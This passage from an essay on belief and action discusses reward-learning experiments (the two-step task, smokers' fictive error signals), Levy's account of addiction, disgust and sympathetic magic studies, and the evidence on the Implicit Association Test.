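They also used simulations to show how a planner with a false belief about the game can look like a mixture of two systems. Suppose a player thinks that choosing symbol A raises the chance of a win on whichever screen follows. If she picks A and wins by the rare route, she becomes more confident in A and picks it again. She is planning from her beliefs about the game, one of which is false, but the standard analysis would wrongly indicate that she is using a model-free system. If most players were like her, the two-step task would provide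 evidence that people often misunderstand instructions, not that belief splits.

The analysis can also fail in the opposite direction. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed that under some versions of the task, a purely model-free learner produces the pattern researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

The best reply comes from an experiment that gave people almost no instructions. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) had 67 healthy volunteers play three sessions of 300 rounds of a simplified version before explaining how it worked. In the first session, people were much more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, and there was no clear sign that the route mattered. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 were using model-based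 learning. The researchers then explained the structure to 41 of the remaining 57, and 21 of those 41 began to plan, compared with one of the 16 who got no explanation.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested the misunderstanding hypothesis by fitting three simulated planners, each with a mistaken picture of the game, to the volunteers' choices. All three explained the choices worse than the standard models did. This makes it harder to attribute all the model-free choices to mistaken planning, but it doesn't rule out every possible misunderstanding, and Feher da Silva and Hare argue that people form a wide variety of them. The effect of the story instructions is also uncertain. When 59 students in Madrid later played the magic-carpet version with the same instructions, their choices again showed a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior, and excluding those who had misunderstood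 made no meaningful difference.

How much people plan depends on what they have been told, so the 39% is not a fixed feature of the human mind. The effect of explanation is also good evidence that beliefs guide the planned choices. Someone who hears that A usually leads to the pink screen can use this on the next round, together with what she already knows about the pink options. A stored value would change only after another win or loss.

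### Whether two is the right number of systems

Even if people understand the game, there may be more than two ways to play it. Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued in 2020 that "model-free" and "model-based" describe algorithms, and that researchers have been too quick to treat each algorithm as a separate process in the brain. Both algorithms depend on other abilities, such as dividing the world into situations, identifying the available actions and recognising what counts as a reward. A change in any of these can change how a learner behaves even if the learning rule stays the same. For example, a player might come to treat "I have just won on blue" as a distinct situation and learn by trial and error that B pays well in it. She would then switch to B after a rare win, as a planner would, but without planning.

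Some strategies fall between the two. A player could store how often each symbol has led to each screen and combine these figures with each screen's current value when she chooses. She would respond at once if the blue screen stopped paying. A rat that learned this way could also pass the devaluation test without simulating a sequence of events. But in a longer sequence, if a route changed at a later step, the player's stored figures for the earlier steps would be out of date until she had gone through those steps again. Drummond and Niv add that people can choose by recalling particular past episodes and repeating what worked, which may be best when they have very little experience.

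There is also evidence that the systems cooperate. In *Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment*, Moran and colleagues had people choose between pairs of lotteries. The participants knew that the computer would run only one lottery from the chosen pair, but they couldn't work out which one until later. Model-free learning can't make this inference, because that requires knowing what each lottery leads to. Yet the participants' model-free learning favoured the lottery that they inferred had produced the outcome.

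If this is right, people's beliefs affect the stored values that later compete with them. A player who draws the wrong conclusion about which lottery ran will reinforce the wrong one, and that mistake may influence her choices after she has forgotten the reasoning. So the two systems are less independent than the strongest version of fractionation requires. They may still conflict when a person chooses, just as she may struggle against a habit she formed deliberately.

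Friston and colleagues, who proposed that habits are "belief-free", think the more important division is between belief-based and belief-free schemes. A belief-based scheme chooses using the probabilities it assigns to things it can't observe, while a belief-free scheme goes straight from what it observes to an action. This division doesn't exactly match the one between planning and repeating. Suppose two players both plan, which makes them both model-based, and neither has tried a blue option for fifty rounds. One remembers only that its chance of paying was 0.4, and keeps avoiding it. The other also keeps track of how unsure she is about that number, and her uncertainty gives her a reason to try the option again. *Active inference and the two-step task* (2022) applied models from the same family to human data from the two-step task.

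On Friston's division, habits contain no beliefs, so a conflict between a habit and a plan is never a conflict between two beliefs. That would fit the view that a stored value is neither a belief nor a desire. But a person's brain could use a belief in this sense to guide her hand movements even if she could say nothing about that belief. So the division does not settle whether the beliefs that guide a person's planning are the ones she reports.

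### Weakness of will as a contest between valuations

If planning and habit can disagree about what to do, that might explain why people do things they think they shouldn't. Weakness of will means freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available action would be better. This looks impossible if, as Davidson assumed, people want most what they judge best and do what they want most. Someone who lights a cigarette would then have to really think that smoking was the better choice.

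The philosopher Julia Haas argued in 2018 that the puzzle depends on treating valuation as a single process. On her account, several systems, including a habitual and a deliberative one, assign values to actions and compete to control what a person does. The person's better judgement comes from deliberation. When another system wins, the person acts against that judgement, and we need not suppose that the judgement was insincere or had changed. The word "wants" in Davidson's argument covers several valuations that may disagree.

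Before, during and after the cigarette, the smoker believes that smoking will harm her. Only one of her valuations takes this into account, so the case is an override that seems to leave her belief whole. Valuations can also conflict because they rest on different estimates of the facts, since "value" can mean either how much someone cares about an outcome or how much reward she expects from an action. In the two-step task, a win counts equally for both learners. After the rare win, their estimates differ only on which symbol is more likely to bring another, which is a question of fact.

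The player still need not have contradictory beliefs, because her stored value for A, like the rat's for the lever, plays no part in inference. Her knowledge of the routes may be consistent but does not fully control her choice. This counts against part of the unity assumption without requiring a second belief, since a single belief may guide some of what a person does and have little effect on the rest.

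Haas's account also has to explain why the winning action is intentional. Someone who absent-mindedly drives to her old address has made a slip, and we wouldn't usually call her weak-willed. A habitual lever press fails Heyes and Dickinson's desire criterion for a similar reason. If the smoker's hand went to the packet out of habit, competition between systems would explain the movement but not her decision to keep smoking once she noticed. Explaining that decision would require the habitual valuation to affect what she wants, or a different desire to be involved.

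The two-step task gives the account only indirect support, because a player who repeats A may never have judged that B was better. Work on addiction is closer to everyday weakness of will. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) links goal-directed behaviour to whether people with alcohol use disorder carry out their intentions about drinking. It also found no significant association between the severity of the disorder and the balance of planning and repetition in the two-step task, which casts doubt on the idea that heavier drinkers simply have stronger model-free systems.

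### What the players know and what they choose

Experimenters rarely ask players what they believe while they play. A w of 0.39 describes how choices respond to wins and routes, but we can't tell from it whether a player who ignored the routes knew about them.

Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found a way to separate knowing the task's structure from using that knowledge to choose. In their version, 57 people chose between two patterns at the top of a screen, and their choice determined which of two patterns appeared at the bottom. The bottom pattern stayed hidden until the player moved the mouse cursor below an invisible line. Since people like to finish quickly, a player who expected the pattern on the left had a reason to move the cursor left before seeing it.

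Their movements showed that they had learned the routes. For 56 of the 57, the cursor reliably crossed the line towards the side where the pattern was more likely to appear, and it went further to that side when the common route was more likely. Yet their choices were mostly model-free, with an average w of 0.24. Even in blocks of rounds where the fitted w was zero, almost all moved the cursor as if they knew the structure. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found something similar in reaction times. In the first session, when choices showed no clear sign of planning, volunteers took about 400 milliseconds to press the next key after a common route and about 514 after a rare one.

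The player seems to have had one correct expectation that influenced her movements much more than her choices. Her movements show that she expected a particular pattern after a particular choice, and nothing in her choices shows that she expected a different one. The data therefore don't establish that she had separate sets of beliefs guiding her movements and her choices.

The player may also have had a good reason not to use what she knew. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning does not improve performance in the original two-step task, and in Konovalov and Krajbich's version the people who planned more did not earn significantly more. When the same people played a game in which the next pattern followed a fixed rule, planning did help, and the average w rose to 0.41. The player need not have conflicting beliefs about the task, any more than someone who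 knows the bus timetable but ignores it because the buses are frequent has conflicting beliefs about buses.

Moving the cursor is still an action, so this experiment compares one kind of behaviour with another. Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder compares action with what people report. In *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017) used a game in which a particle flies from the centre of a large circle to its edge. On each round, the player places a bucket on the edge to catch the particle and says how confident she is in the position. Normally, people who are more confident move the bucket less. In the patients, confidence and movement were more loosely connected. *Consistency within change* (2024) explains that the patients adjusted the bucket too much in response to new outcomes.

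A patient who says she is fairly sure of the position and then moves the bucket a long way is a better candidate for a split than anyone in the two-step task. But her movement might express caution, or an urge to correct every miss, and either would be override. The evidence for this gap between confidence and action is also unsettled. Seow and Gillan tested 437 people online and found a similar gap in those with more compulsive symptoms, but it came from inflated confidence instead of excessive movement (*Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, 2020). *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) found no such gap using a different task, and cites two other studies that failed to find it in small groups of patients, though all three studies may have been too small to detect it.

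A more direct test would stop the two-step task just after a win by the rare route and ask the player which symbol now gives her the better chance. If she said B and then picked A, her choice would contradict her stated belief about that choice. The experimenter would still have to offer enough money for the better answer to make planning worthwhile, and check that she wasn't picking A out of curiosity.

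## Smokers whose brains register missed gains that their bets ignore

The two-step task records how people learn from what they won, but people also learn from what they could have won. Someone who wins a £10 bet on a horse at 20 to 1 may wish she had bet £50, and that may change her stake on the next race. Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague (2008), in *Smokers’ brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*, asked whether smokers learn from missed gains as other people do. Addicts keep taking a drug even when they can see the harm it does them and what they give up for it. An addict's brain might fail to register outcomes that didn't happen, or it might register them without any effect on what she does. Only in the second case would she have information that plays no part in her choices.

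### The investment game

A player starts with $100 and sees part of the price history of a real stock market. She moves a slider to invest anything from none to all of her money, and the next piece of the history appears less than a second later, along with her new total. She makes twenty bets in each of ten markets.

The fictive error is the difference between what another choice would have earned and what the actual choice earned. When the price rises, the best choice would have been to invest everything, so:

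fictive error over gains = rise − (bet × rise)

If she invests 40% of her money and the price rises by 5%, she gains 0.4 × 5% = 2% and misses out on 5% − 2% = 3%. A simple model-free learner would learn only from the 2% gain.

In *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task*, Lohrenz, McCabe and colleagues (2007) had 54 people play this game in a scanner. Fictive errors strongly predicted how people changed their investments and correlated with activity in brain areas that receive dopamine.

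The researchers compared fictive errors with experienced errors, which are ordinary reward prediction errors. They didn't ask players what they expected to gain, so they estimated it from the size of the bet, assuming that someone who invests a lot expects to gain a lot. To make bets and gains comparable, they measured both in standard deviations from the player's average. If a player's bet is one standard deviation above her average and her gain is only half a standard deviation above, her experienced error is −0.5.

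### How the smokers bet

Chiu and colleagues recruited 31 people who smoked an average of about 19 cigarettes a day and were not trying to quit. Each smoker played the game in a scanner on two days. On one day they smoked as usual and then smoked until they were satisfied, and on the other they had not smoked since midnight. Breath tests and questionnaires confirmed that the smokers had taken in less smoke and felt more craving on the day they abstained. The researchers compared the smokers' data with data from 31 non-smokers in the 2007 study.

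They then predicted each bet from the previous bet, the size of any rise or fall in the price, and the player's latest gain or loss. The fictive error is the rise minus the gain, so a player who responds to missed gains should bet more after a bigger rise, and less if she gained more from a rise of the same size.

If the price rises by 5%, a player who had invested 40% misses a gain of 3%, while one who had invested 90% misses only 0.5%. Among non-smokers, the rise pushes up the first player's next bet by more than the second's, but among smokers it has about the same effect on both. The size of the rise helped to predict the next bet in both groups. The player's actual gain had a clear negative effect in non-smokers, but its effect in smokers was not statistically significant on either day. Direct comparisons between the groups gave P values below 0.04 and 0.02.

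So the difference between the groups came from the term for money that players had actually made. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smokers may not have been treating their gains as rewards. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that smokers bet more after larger experienced errors, since these errors grow with the gain. Experienced errors influenced smokers' bets more strongly after they had smoked. When smokers had abstained, the errors influenced their bets about as much as they influenced non-smokers' bets.

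In the scans, the ventral caudate, part of the striatum, responded to fictive errors in non-smokers and in smokers on both days. Chiu and colleagues concluded that smokers' brains compute the missed gain but that it doesn't guide their choices.

### Reasons to doubt the gap

The smokers' caudate may have been responding to price rises rather than to missed gains. A missed gain tends to be large when the price rises a lot, so a brain area that responded only to rises would also appear to respond to fictive errors. Chiu and colleagues removed the overlap between fictive and experienced errors before they looked for a response, but they did not report how the brain responded to the rise itself. Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues (2015), in *Belief about Nicotine Selectively Modulates Value and Reward Prediction Error Signals*, later found that smokers' striatum responds to changes in the market price.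 Price rises did influence the smokers' bets, so if the caudate response in 2008 was partly a response to rises, there may have been little or no gap between brain and behaviour.

The non-smokers' negative response to gains also has a possible explanation that doesn't involve missed gains. People sometimes put aside part of the money they have just made, and those who do will bet less after a large gain whether or not they think about what they could have made.

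The comparison group could have exaggerated the difference, because the non-smokers came from the sample in which the researchers had first found the effect of missed gains. Effects often shrink in new samples, so a new group of non-smokers might have seemed less responsive to missed gains.

Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, partly answer this worry by finding the effect again in 63 healthy adults. In half the markets, they told people that every decision counted. In the other half, they told them to think like a professional trader, who makes many such decisions and cares only about coming out ahead overall. They estimated that when every decision counted, a 5% rise increased the next bet by about 0.19 standard deviations if the player had invested 40%, and by about 0.11 if the player had invested 90%. When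 people thought like traders, the estimates were about 0.20 and 0.18. Missed gains no longer had a significant effect on the next bet, while the influence of experienced errors barely changed.

So an instruction can make healthy people bet much as the smokers did. The evidence for the change was weaker (P = 0.06) when the researchers compared estimates for each person instead of pooling everyone's bets. The researchers also classified 31 of the healthy people as "fictive learners", who bet less after larger gains from a given rise, and 29 as learners from experienced error, who bet more. They divided people this way after seeing the data, and random variation alone would put some people in each group. Still, it is hard to treat the smokers' pattern as a mark of addiction if many healthy people show it too.

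Smokers and non-smokers also earned about the same. Chiu and colleagues had designed the game so that no strategy should pay better than another, which let them study learning without differences in earnings affecting the results. But it also means that smokers lost nothing by disregarding missed gains. A player who thinks the last price change is a poor guide to the next has a good reason to disregard missed gains.

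The statistics also leave doubt about how general the result is. Chiu and colleagues call their analysis of bets a mixed-effects regression, which would allow for differences between people, but the software function they name fits an ordinary regression. If they pooled the bets as if they were independent, their P values make the result look more certain for smokers in general than it is. For the scans, they used a threshold of P < 0.001 without correcting for the many places they tested, although they counted only clusters of at least five neighbouring points. About one in a thousand points with no real response would pass that threshold by chance. A response could also pass it in each group and still be stronger in one group than another.

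Researchers can't randomly assign people to smoke for years, so the study can't show whether smoking caused the difference. People who pay less attention to missed gains may be more likely to start smoking, or some other trait may lead to both.

### Dopamine and what might have happened

These scans, like those in the two-step task, can't show what dopamine was doing. Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine more directly in 2016, in people with Parkinson's disease who played the investment game during brain surgery. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* reports that they found rapid changes in dopamine that carried information about both reward prediction errors and what would have happened under another choice. When the price rises, a player who has invested very little may gain more than she expected and still have reason to regret not investing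 more, and her dopamine response would reflect both.

If one chemical signal combines the two errors, they look more like two sources for a single estimate than the products of separate systems. Smokers' bets depended on only one of the errors, which would then be puzzling unless the brain separates them again later. *An efficiency framework* suggests that the counterfactual part may instead come from a second system, which is well suited to predicting unpleasant events and responds in nearly the opposite way from the reward signal.

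These recordings come from people whose disease damages the dopamine system, so healthy brains may differ. In *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum*, Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague (2016) compared the recordings with brain scans from the same game, but the scans came from different people. The recordings also don't explain the 2008 study's result, because they include no comparison of smokers with non-smokers.

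### Whether a missed gain was a belief

Even if, despite these doubts, the smokers' brains did register missed gains that had no effect on their bets, this would not mean that the smokers had contradictory beliefs. A player who invests 40% before a 5% rise has gained 2% and missed 3%, and she can believe both without contradiction. She would contradict herself only if she also believed that she had missed nothing. Her bets don't show that she believed this, just as walking past a shop's sale doesn't show that someone believes the prices haven't changed.

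She probably had a true belief that didn't affect her bets. She had just chosen how much to invest, and the screen showed her how far the price had risen. If the experimenter had asked whether she would have made more by investing everything, she would surely have said yes. In that case, she had one belief, which guided what she would say but not how she bet.

Chiu and colleagues speculate that smokers may have trouble using information about missed gains because their prefrontal control of behaviour is weak. They note that smokers tend to choose smaller rewards now over larger ones later, which might be another sign of the same problem. But their experiment didn't test this explanation, and it can't distinguish smokers who can't act on a missed gain from smokers who see no point in doing so. An experimenter could separate the two by changing the game so that missed gains did predict the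 next price, and telling the players. If smokers then used their missed gains to place better bets, the information must have been available to them all along.

The caudate response is separate from what the player knew, and it may not be a belief. A thermometer responds to temperature without having beliefs about it. Representationalists require that a belief be available for reasoning or planning, and there is no evidence that the smokers could use the caudate response in either. Chiu and colleagues found that it had no effect on smokers' bets, and they didn't test whether it affected what the smokers said or inferred. So the stronger the evidence that missed gains didn't influence smokers' behaviour, the weaker the case for calling this brain response a belief. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist would have even less reason to call it one.

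One finding hints that the response had some other effect. Among smokers who had gone without cigarettes, those with stronger cravings also had a stronger response to fictive errors in the rostral anterior cingulate, a region near the front of the brain. But this correlation involves a different area from the caudate, and it doesn't show that missed gains caused the craving or that craving changed how people saw their missed gains.

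If the 2008 result holds up, the best explanation is that smokers had an ordinary belief about what they could have earned and a brain response that tracked roughly the same quantity without being a belief. Neither conflicts with another belief. The smokers could work out their missed gains from the screen, so the brain response isn't needed to show that they knew about them.

Other experiments suggest that "compute, but ignore" doesn't describe smokers in general. *Aberrant neural computation of social controllability in nicotine-dependent humans* used a task in which people's current choices could affect what happened later. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded more weakly in smokers than in non-smokers to the values of choices projected two steps ahead, so the smokers had less of a signal to ignore.

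The investment game also didn't involve smoking, so it can't show whether a smoker believes that cigarettes will harm her, or whether she would weigh damage to her lungs as she weighs a missed 3%. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* comes closer to a conflict between words and actions, because it compared what smokers said about future rewards with what they chose. They said they valued these rewards more than their choices suggested, and the discrepancy was larger than in non-smokers. But a false belief about their own preferences could explain this, without a second belief that contradicts it. According to the paper, the discrepancy need not even reflect poor self-knowledge.

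### Levy's oscillating judgements

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that conflicting judgements do play a part in addiction, but that the addict holds them at different times. In *Addiction as a disorder of belief* (2014), he argues that an addict may sincerely judge that she ought to abstain, and later judge that taking the drug is best on this occasion. When she takes it, she is doing what she then thinks best. Levy allows that an observer can ascribe both judgements to her, "though not simultaneously". On the list of four kinds of conflict, this is a change of mind, but Levy still regards it as a loss of control because new evidence doesn't cause the change.

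Levy bases his argument on how addicts behave. An addict may have to find money, contact a dealer, travel to meet him and then find somewhere private, and she may change her plan if the price goes up or a policeman appears. It is hard to see how an irresistible urge could produce such a long and flexible series of actions, so Levy infers that a judgement in favour of taking the drug guides these actions. The same person may also spend a lot of time and money on avoiding drugs, which supports ascribing the opposite judgement to her at other times.

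Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, sets out a mechanism based on reward prediction errors. In experiments with monkeys, dopamine activity rose when the animals unexpectedly received fruit juice. Once they had learned that a light or a tone came before the juice, dopamine activity rose at the light or tone instead of at the juice, which they now expected. Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, so on Levy's account they can keep producing the brain's response to an unexpected reward even when the user knows exactly what to expect. Things associated with the drug also raise dopamine, so they seem to be signs of an unusually large reward.

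Levy suggests that the brain responds to this error by revising its picture of the world. Suppose a woman who has given up a drug runs into a friend she used to take it with. She may feel that an evening together would be fun, without realising that the feeling comes from her friend's association with the drug. They go to a bar where they used to take it, which produces another error and another revision. At the end of the evening she may judge that taking the drug just this once is the best choice. She can tell herself that this is an exception to her resolution, because she has had a stressful day or doesn't want to offend her friend.

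This account explains how someone can plan carefully to do what she had resolved not to do, but careful planning doesn't show that she judges it best. A man can carefully arrange an affair while thinking throughout that he ought to call it off. An addict's plan shows that she intends to get the drug and has beliefs about how to get it. To find out whether her judgement has changed too, someone would need to ask her on the way to the dealer. Levy would expect her to say that taking the drug is best this time. If she sincerely says that she shouldn't be doing this, her judgement hasn't changed and something is overriding it.

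The argument from planning is also weaker for a smoker with a packet in her pocket. Levy accepts that impulse or habit can explain many cases of someone taking a drug that is within reach. His account fits better if she has thrown the packet away and has to drive to a shop at midnight. Even then, she may keep believing that smoking will harm her. On Levy's account, she changes her view of what she ought to do now, which she can do by giving more weight to tonight's pleasure. But if she tells herself that one cigarette won't hurt, she has also changed her mind about a fact.

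Levy acknowledges that the evidence for his mechanism is uncertain. Some studies find that the dopamine response adapts to drugs with repeated use, and that signals for drugs and for other rewards produce responses of similar size. If so, he says, the shifts in judgement he describes may be the same as those in ordinary weakness of will, and something else must explain what is distinctive about addiction.

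The investment study neither supports nor undermines Levy's account. Its smokers weren't trying to quit, so they had no resolution to abandon, and the researchers didn't ask them for any judgements. They also appeared to disregard missed gains just as much whether or not they had just smoked, whereas the addicts Levy describes change their minds when something reminds them of the drug.

### What smokers are told about nicotine

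If beliefs and reward learning belonged to completely separate systems, changing someone's belief should not affect her reward learning. Gu and colleagues tested this in a 2015 study by changing what smokers believed about a cigarette. Twenty-four smokers each came to the laboratory four times. At each visit, a smoker received either a cigarette containing nicotine or one with only a tenth as much, and staff told her that it did or did not contain nicotine. The four visits covered every combination of cigarette and information. After smoking each cigarette, she played the investment game in a scanner.

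When smokers had been given nicotine, what they had been told about the cigarette affected how they bet. A price change influenced the next bet more when they had been told it contained nicotine (3.82) than when they had been told it didn't (2.75), and so did the experienced error (0.22 versus 0.16). Gu and colleagues also found weaker responses in the striatum to price changes and experienced errors when smokers thought they had smoked no nicotine. Activity in visual areas hardly differed, so the smokers were probably not just paying less attention to the screen.

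The evidence is stronger for price changes than for prediction errors. In the parts of the striatum that Gu and colleagues selected using an earlier study, the effect on responses to prediction errors was not statistically significant on either side of the brain. They analysed responses to price changes and experienced errors but not to missed gains, so we can't tell from the experiment whether smokers' beliefs alter their responses to those.

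Even so, the effect on bets is strong evidence against complete separation, but weaker evidence that belief and reward learning form a single system. Whether a cigarette contained nicotine has nothing to do with whether a share price will keep rising, so learning that it did gives a smoker no reason to pay more attention to price changes. Her belief therefore doesn't affect her bets through inference. It seems to act more as a cup of coffee might, by changing how strongly she responds to whatever happens next. In Moran and colleagues' lottery experiment, by contrast, participants inferred which lottery had paid them, and that inference determined which stored value went up.

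Another version of the investment game suggests that the striatum's response depends on the social setting. In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, players saw a partner's bet after learning their own result. The difference between the two bets influenced the players' next bet and produced a response in the striatum, although it did not affect their earnings. Neither effect appeared when the partner was a computer. But the computer bet at random, so players may have disregarded its bets because they were uninformative rather than because they came from a computer.

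The effect of belief on craving makes more sense, because someone who thinks she has just had nicotine has a reason to expect relief. *Belief about nicotine modulates subjective craving and insula activity in deprived smokers* reports that a cigarette containing nicotine reduced craving when smokers were told that it contained nicotine, but not when they were told that it didn't. What they were told made no such difference when the cigarette was a placebo, so the belief alone wasn't enough.

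## People whose reactions contradict what they sincerely say

A smoker may believe that smoking will harm her and light up anyway because she craves a cigarette. A craving doesn't explain why someone hesitates to drink sugar water from a bottle that she has just labeled "poison" herself, even though she knows and says that the bottle holds only sugar. Her hesitation would make sense if she also believed that the bottle held poison, so she seems a better candidate than the smoker for having two contradictory beliefs.

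### Sugar labelled as poison

In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) tested 50 people for signs of sympathetic magic, the idea that things share hidden properties if they look alike or have touched. Nemeroff and Rozin describe the procedure in a chapter of *Imagining the Impossible* (Rosengren, Johnson and Harris, 2000). Each participant watched an experimenter pour sugar from a shop-bought box into two clean bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sucrose" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". The experimenter stirred powder from each bottle into a separate glass of water and asked how willing the participant was to sip from each glass. Many participants were reluctant to drink from the "cyanide" glass, although they acknowledged that both glasses contained only sugar and water.

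In another test, most participants preferred an ordinary piece of fudge to one shaped like dog faeces. Many were also far less willing to hold fake vomit made of rubber in their mouths than a new rubber sink stopper. These reactions are easier to explain without a false belief, because something can look disgusting to a person who knows exactly what it is. Simpson, Anthony and colleagues (2007) argued in *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response* that the fudge test's methods made the reaction hard to interpret. They showed photographs to 105 people and asked separately how disgusting each object was in general and as something to eat.

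In 1994, Nemeroff and Rozin asked 36 people to imagine that someone else had worn a sweater, and to rate how they would feel about wearing it themselves after various attempts to purify it. The previous wearer might be a lover, an enemy, someone with hepatitis or an evil person such as Hitler. Washing improved the ratings a lot if the previous wearer was ill, but much less if the wearer was evil. Contact with someone of the opposite character, such as having Mother Teresa wear Hitler's sweater, generally worked best on sweaters that carried a moral taint. Jenson describes participants refusing to put on a real sweater, but in Nemeroff and Rozin's own account of the 1994 study, participants only imagined wearing one.

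A person might refuse to wear Hitler's sweater because it would feel like an insult to his victims. That refusal would express a value and wouldn't require believing that the sweater could transmit his evil. Knowing what people would give up to avoid such a sweater helps show whether they think it can harm them. In *Head versus heart*, Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007) asked people about a sweater that a convicted murderer had worn for a day and that had then been thoroughly laundered. Some people rated how pleasant it would be to wear it alone in their room for three hours. Others chose between it and a new sweater, or said how much they would pay not to wear it. The table gives the percentage in each group who showed no aversion.

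| Group | Rating | Choice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, March 1994 | 23% | 11% | 57% |
| People called for jury service, 2002 | 17% | 13% | 66% |

The same pattern appeared within individuals. Thirty-two students answered questions about two versions of the sweater twice, two months apart, once with ratings and once with money. In 20 of their 64 pairs of answers, only one answer showed an aversion, and in 19 of those it was the rating.

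Rozin, Grant and colleagues concluded that money encourages people to act on reason rather than feeling. Another explanation is that the aversion is real but too mild for people to pay to avoid the sweater. Neither explanation fits well with a belief that the sweater is dangerous, since someone who believed that would presumably pay at least a few dollars to avoid it. The payments were hypothetical, though, and a sizeable minority said they would pay.

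### Juliet and her students

The other example, from Schwitzgebel, is fictional. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, concluded that the races are equally intelligent, and sincerely argues for this view. Yet on the first day of each term, the black students in her class never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student than from a white one. Her grading shows the same bias, and when she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to recognise a black applicant as the most capable than she would need for a white applicant.

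Juliet's case differs from the sugar drinker's in two ways that matter for what each of them believes. First, the sugar drinker notices the conflict, whereas Juliet may not know she is biased. Rozin, Grant and colleagues report that people in such experiments often laugh at themselves or almost apologise. Second, Juliet's reactions look more like judgements about the thing she has an opinion on than the drinker's do. It is hard to be surprised by a clever remark without having expected something less clever, but someone can shrink from a glass without expecting anything in particular to happen.

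Because Schwitzgebel invented Juliet, he can stipulate that she is sincere and that her bias is pervasive. Field experiments can partly answer whether many real people resemble her. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that they had sent employers made-up job applications, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls than those with black-sounding names. But the study doesn't show what the employers would sincerely have said about race. To find people like Juliet, researchers need to measure both what someone says and how she reacts.

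### How the Implicit Association Test works

The most widely used attempt to do this is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Jenson describes the version that measures attitudes to race in the United States. Participants first say anonymously whether they prefer European Americans, prefer African Americans or like both equally. They then sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one part of the test, they press one key for European American faces and for good words such as "joy", and the other for African American faces and for bad words such as "horrible". In another part, the pairings are swapped.

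Most people are slower when African American faces share a key with good words, and researchers use the difference in speed as the measure of bias. They usually divide it by how much the person's response times vary. If someone averages 700 milliseconds with the first pairing and 850 with the second, and her response times have a standard deviation of 300, her score is:

(850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5

A score of zero would mean that the pairing made no difference. Half the participants usually start with each pairing, because practice with the first can slow people down on the second.

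Jenson cites a review of data that Lane and colleagues collected online and published in 2007. On two race tasks, the average preference for white people was 0.80 standard deviations from neutral on the IAT but only 0.31 on the questionnaire. When asked about their preference, participants most often said they liked both groups equally. Jenson concludes that two ways of detecting belief give contradictory results.

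The gap between 0.80 and 0.31 doesn't by itself show how many people hold an opinion that conflicts with their reactions. The two scales measure different things in different units, and the averages include people who openly say they prefer white people. The standard test also has people sort good and bad words, not words about intelligence. A person could associate black faces with unpleasant words because of films and news reports she has seen, without having any view about anyone's intelligence. Jenson replies that racist attitudes usually rest on racist beliefs, so the test detects beliefs indirectly. That may be true of people who openly hold such attitudes, but the dispute is over whether it is true of people like Juliet.

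### How well the test predicts behaviour

A high score would still be good evidence of a Juliet-like split if it reliably went with biased behaviour. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.24 between race IAT scores and behaviour towards black and white people. Questionnaire answers correlated less with behaviour, at about 0.12. Frederick Oswald and colleagues reanalysed the evidence on race and ethnicity in 2013 and put the figure for the IAT at about 0.15, which was not clearly better than for questionnaires. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 reports with more than 36,000 participants and found an average of about 0.10.

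A correlation of 0.10 is very weak. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 people with above-average scores would also behave with above-average bias, compared with 50 by chance. Kurdi and colleagues pointed out that the results varied widely with the quality of the methods. The correlation was about 0.37 in studies that measured behaviour towards both races and matched the test closely to the behaviour, and about 0.02 in studies that did neither and had other weaknesses. The average may therefore underestimate how well a well-designed test predicts behaviour, but the 0.37 figure comes from few studies.

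Changing people's scores also seems to have little effect on their behaviour. In 2019 Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues combined 492 studies of procedures meant to change scores on the IAT and similar tests, with more than 87,000 participants in total. Many procedures changed scores slightly, but the changes in scores didn't explain any changes in behaviour. If an IAT score measured a belief that guided action, weakening the belief should have affected what people did. But most of these studies lasted a single session, so they provide little evidence about what a lasting change would do.

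Researchers still disagree about what to conclude. Edouard Machery, a philosopher, argued in 2022 that weak prediction and unstable scores cast doubt on measuring a person's implicit attitudes at all. When someone takes the test twice, the two scores typically correlate at only about 0.5. Kirsten Morehouse and Mahzarin Banaji defended the race IAT in a 2024 review, partly by pointing to regional averages, which are more closely associated with outcomes that differ by race than individual scores are. Averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual scores, but regional averages may reflect people's surroundings as much as anything in their heads, and they don't show whether a particular professor is like Juliet.

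This weakens one of the main sources of evidence that people have hidden beliefs about race. There may still be people like Juliet, since a noisy test can miss a real state. We therefore have to judge the philosophical accounts of her case mainly by how well they describe someone with her mix of opinions and reactions, and by experiments that change such reactions in informative ways.

### Alief

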